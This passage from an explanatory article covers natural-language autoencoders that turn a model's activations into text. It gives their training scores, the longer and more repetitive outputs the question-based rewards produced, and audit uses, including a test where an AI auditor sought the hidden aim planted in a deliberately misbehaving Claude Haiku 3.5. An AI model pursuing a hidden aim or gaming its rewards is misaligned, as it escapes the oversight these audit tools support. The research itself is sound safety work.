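where $x$ is the original passage and the $\lambda$ weights sum to 1. $G$ and $D$ measure how well another model can answer questions about the passage's gist and details from the candidate alone. $A$ is an F1 score for proper names and numbers. An invented name lowers $A$, so this part of the score penalizes some additions directly.

Four rounds of this training raised the score for details from 0.50 to 0.62 on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, while the best earlier method scored 0.53. On clinical summaries, a kind of text outside the training data, the model invented patient names far less often than earlier methods trained on questions and answers.

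However, the outputs grew from 27 to 49 words, and the share consisting largely of repeated phrases rose from 0.6% to 28%. With Mistral Small, the larger of the two models tested, that share reached 56%. The question-based rewards favour text that contains the right answer somewhere, so they may encourage longer outputs. The same model supplied these rewards and graded the final answers.

### Use in audits

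Explanations with many false details can still help researchers investigate a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor had to discover the hidden aim of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

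An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt contained any obvious clue. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer.

The explanations can also reveal information that a model has but does not report well. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate reading explanations of its own activations than reading the original text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone, so this advantage may disappear for questions that a capable model can already answer.

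These uses depend mostly on broad themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and repeated references to Russian are more informative than a single invented quotation. Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming important findings with other methods.

That advice is hardest to follow where the explanations would be most valuable. The faulty translations confirmed the suspicion about Russian, and in the auditing test, the researchers knew the hidden aim because they had put it there. Šekrst and Geld point out that when a deployed model has a hidden aim, there is no known answer to check the explanations against.
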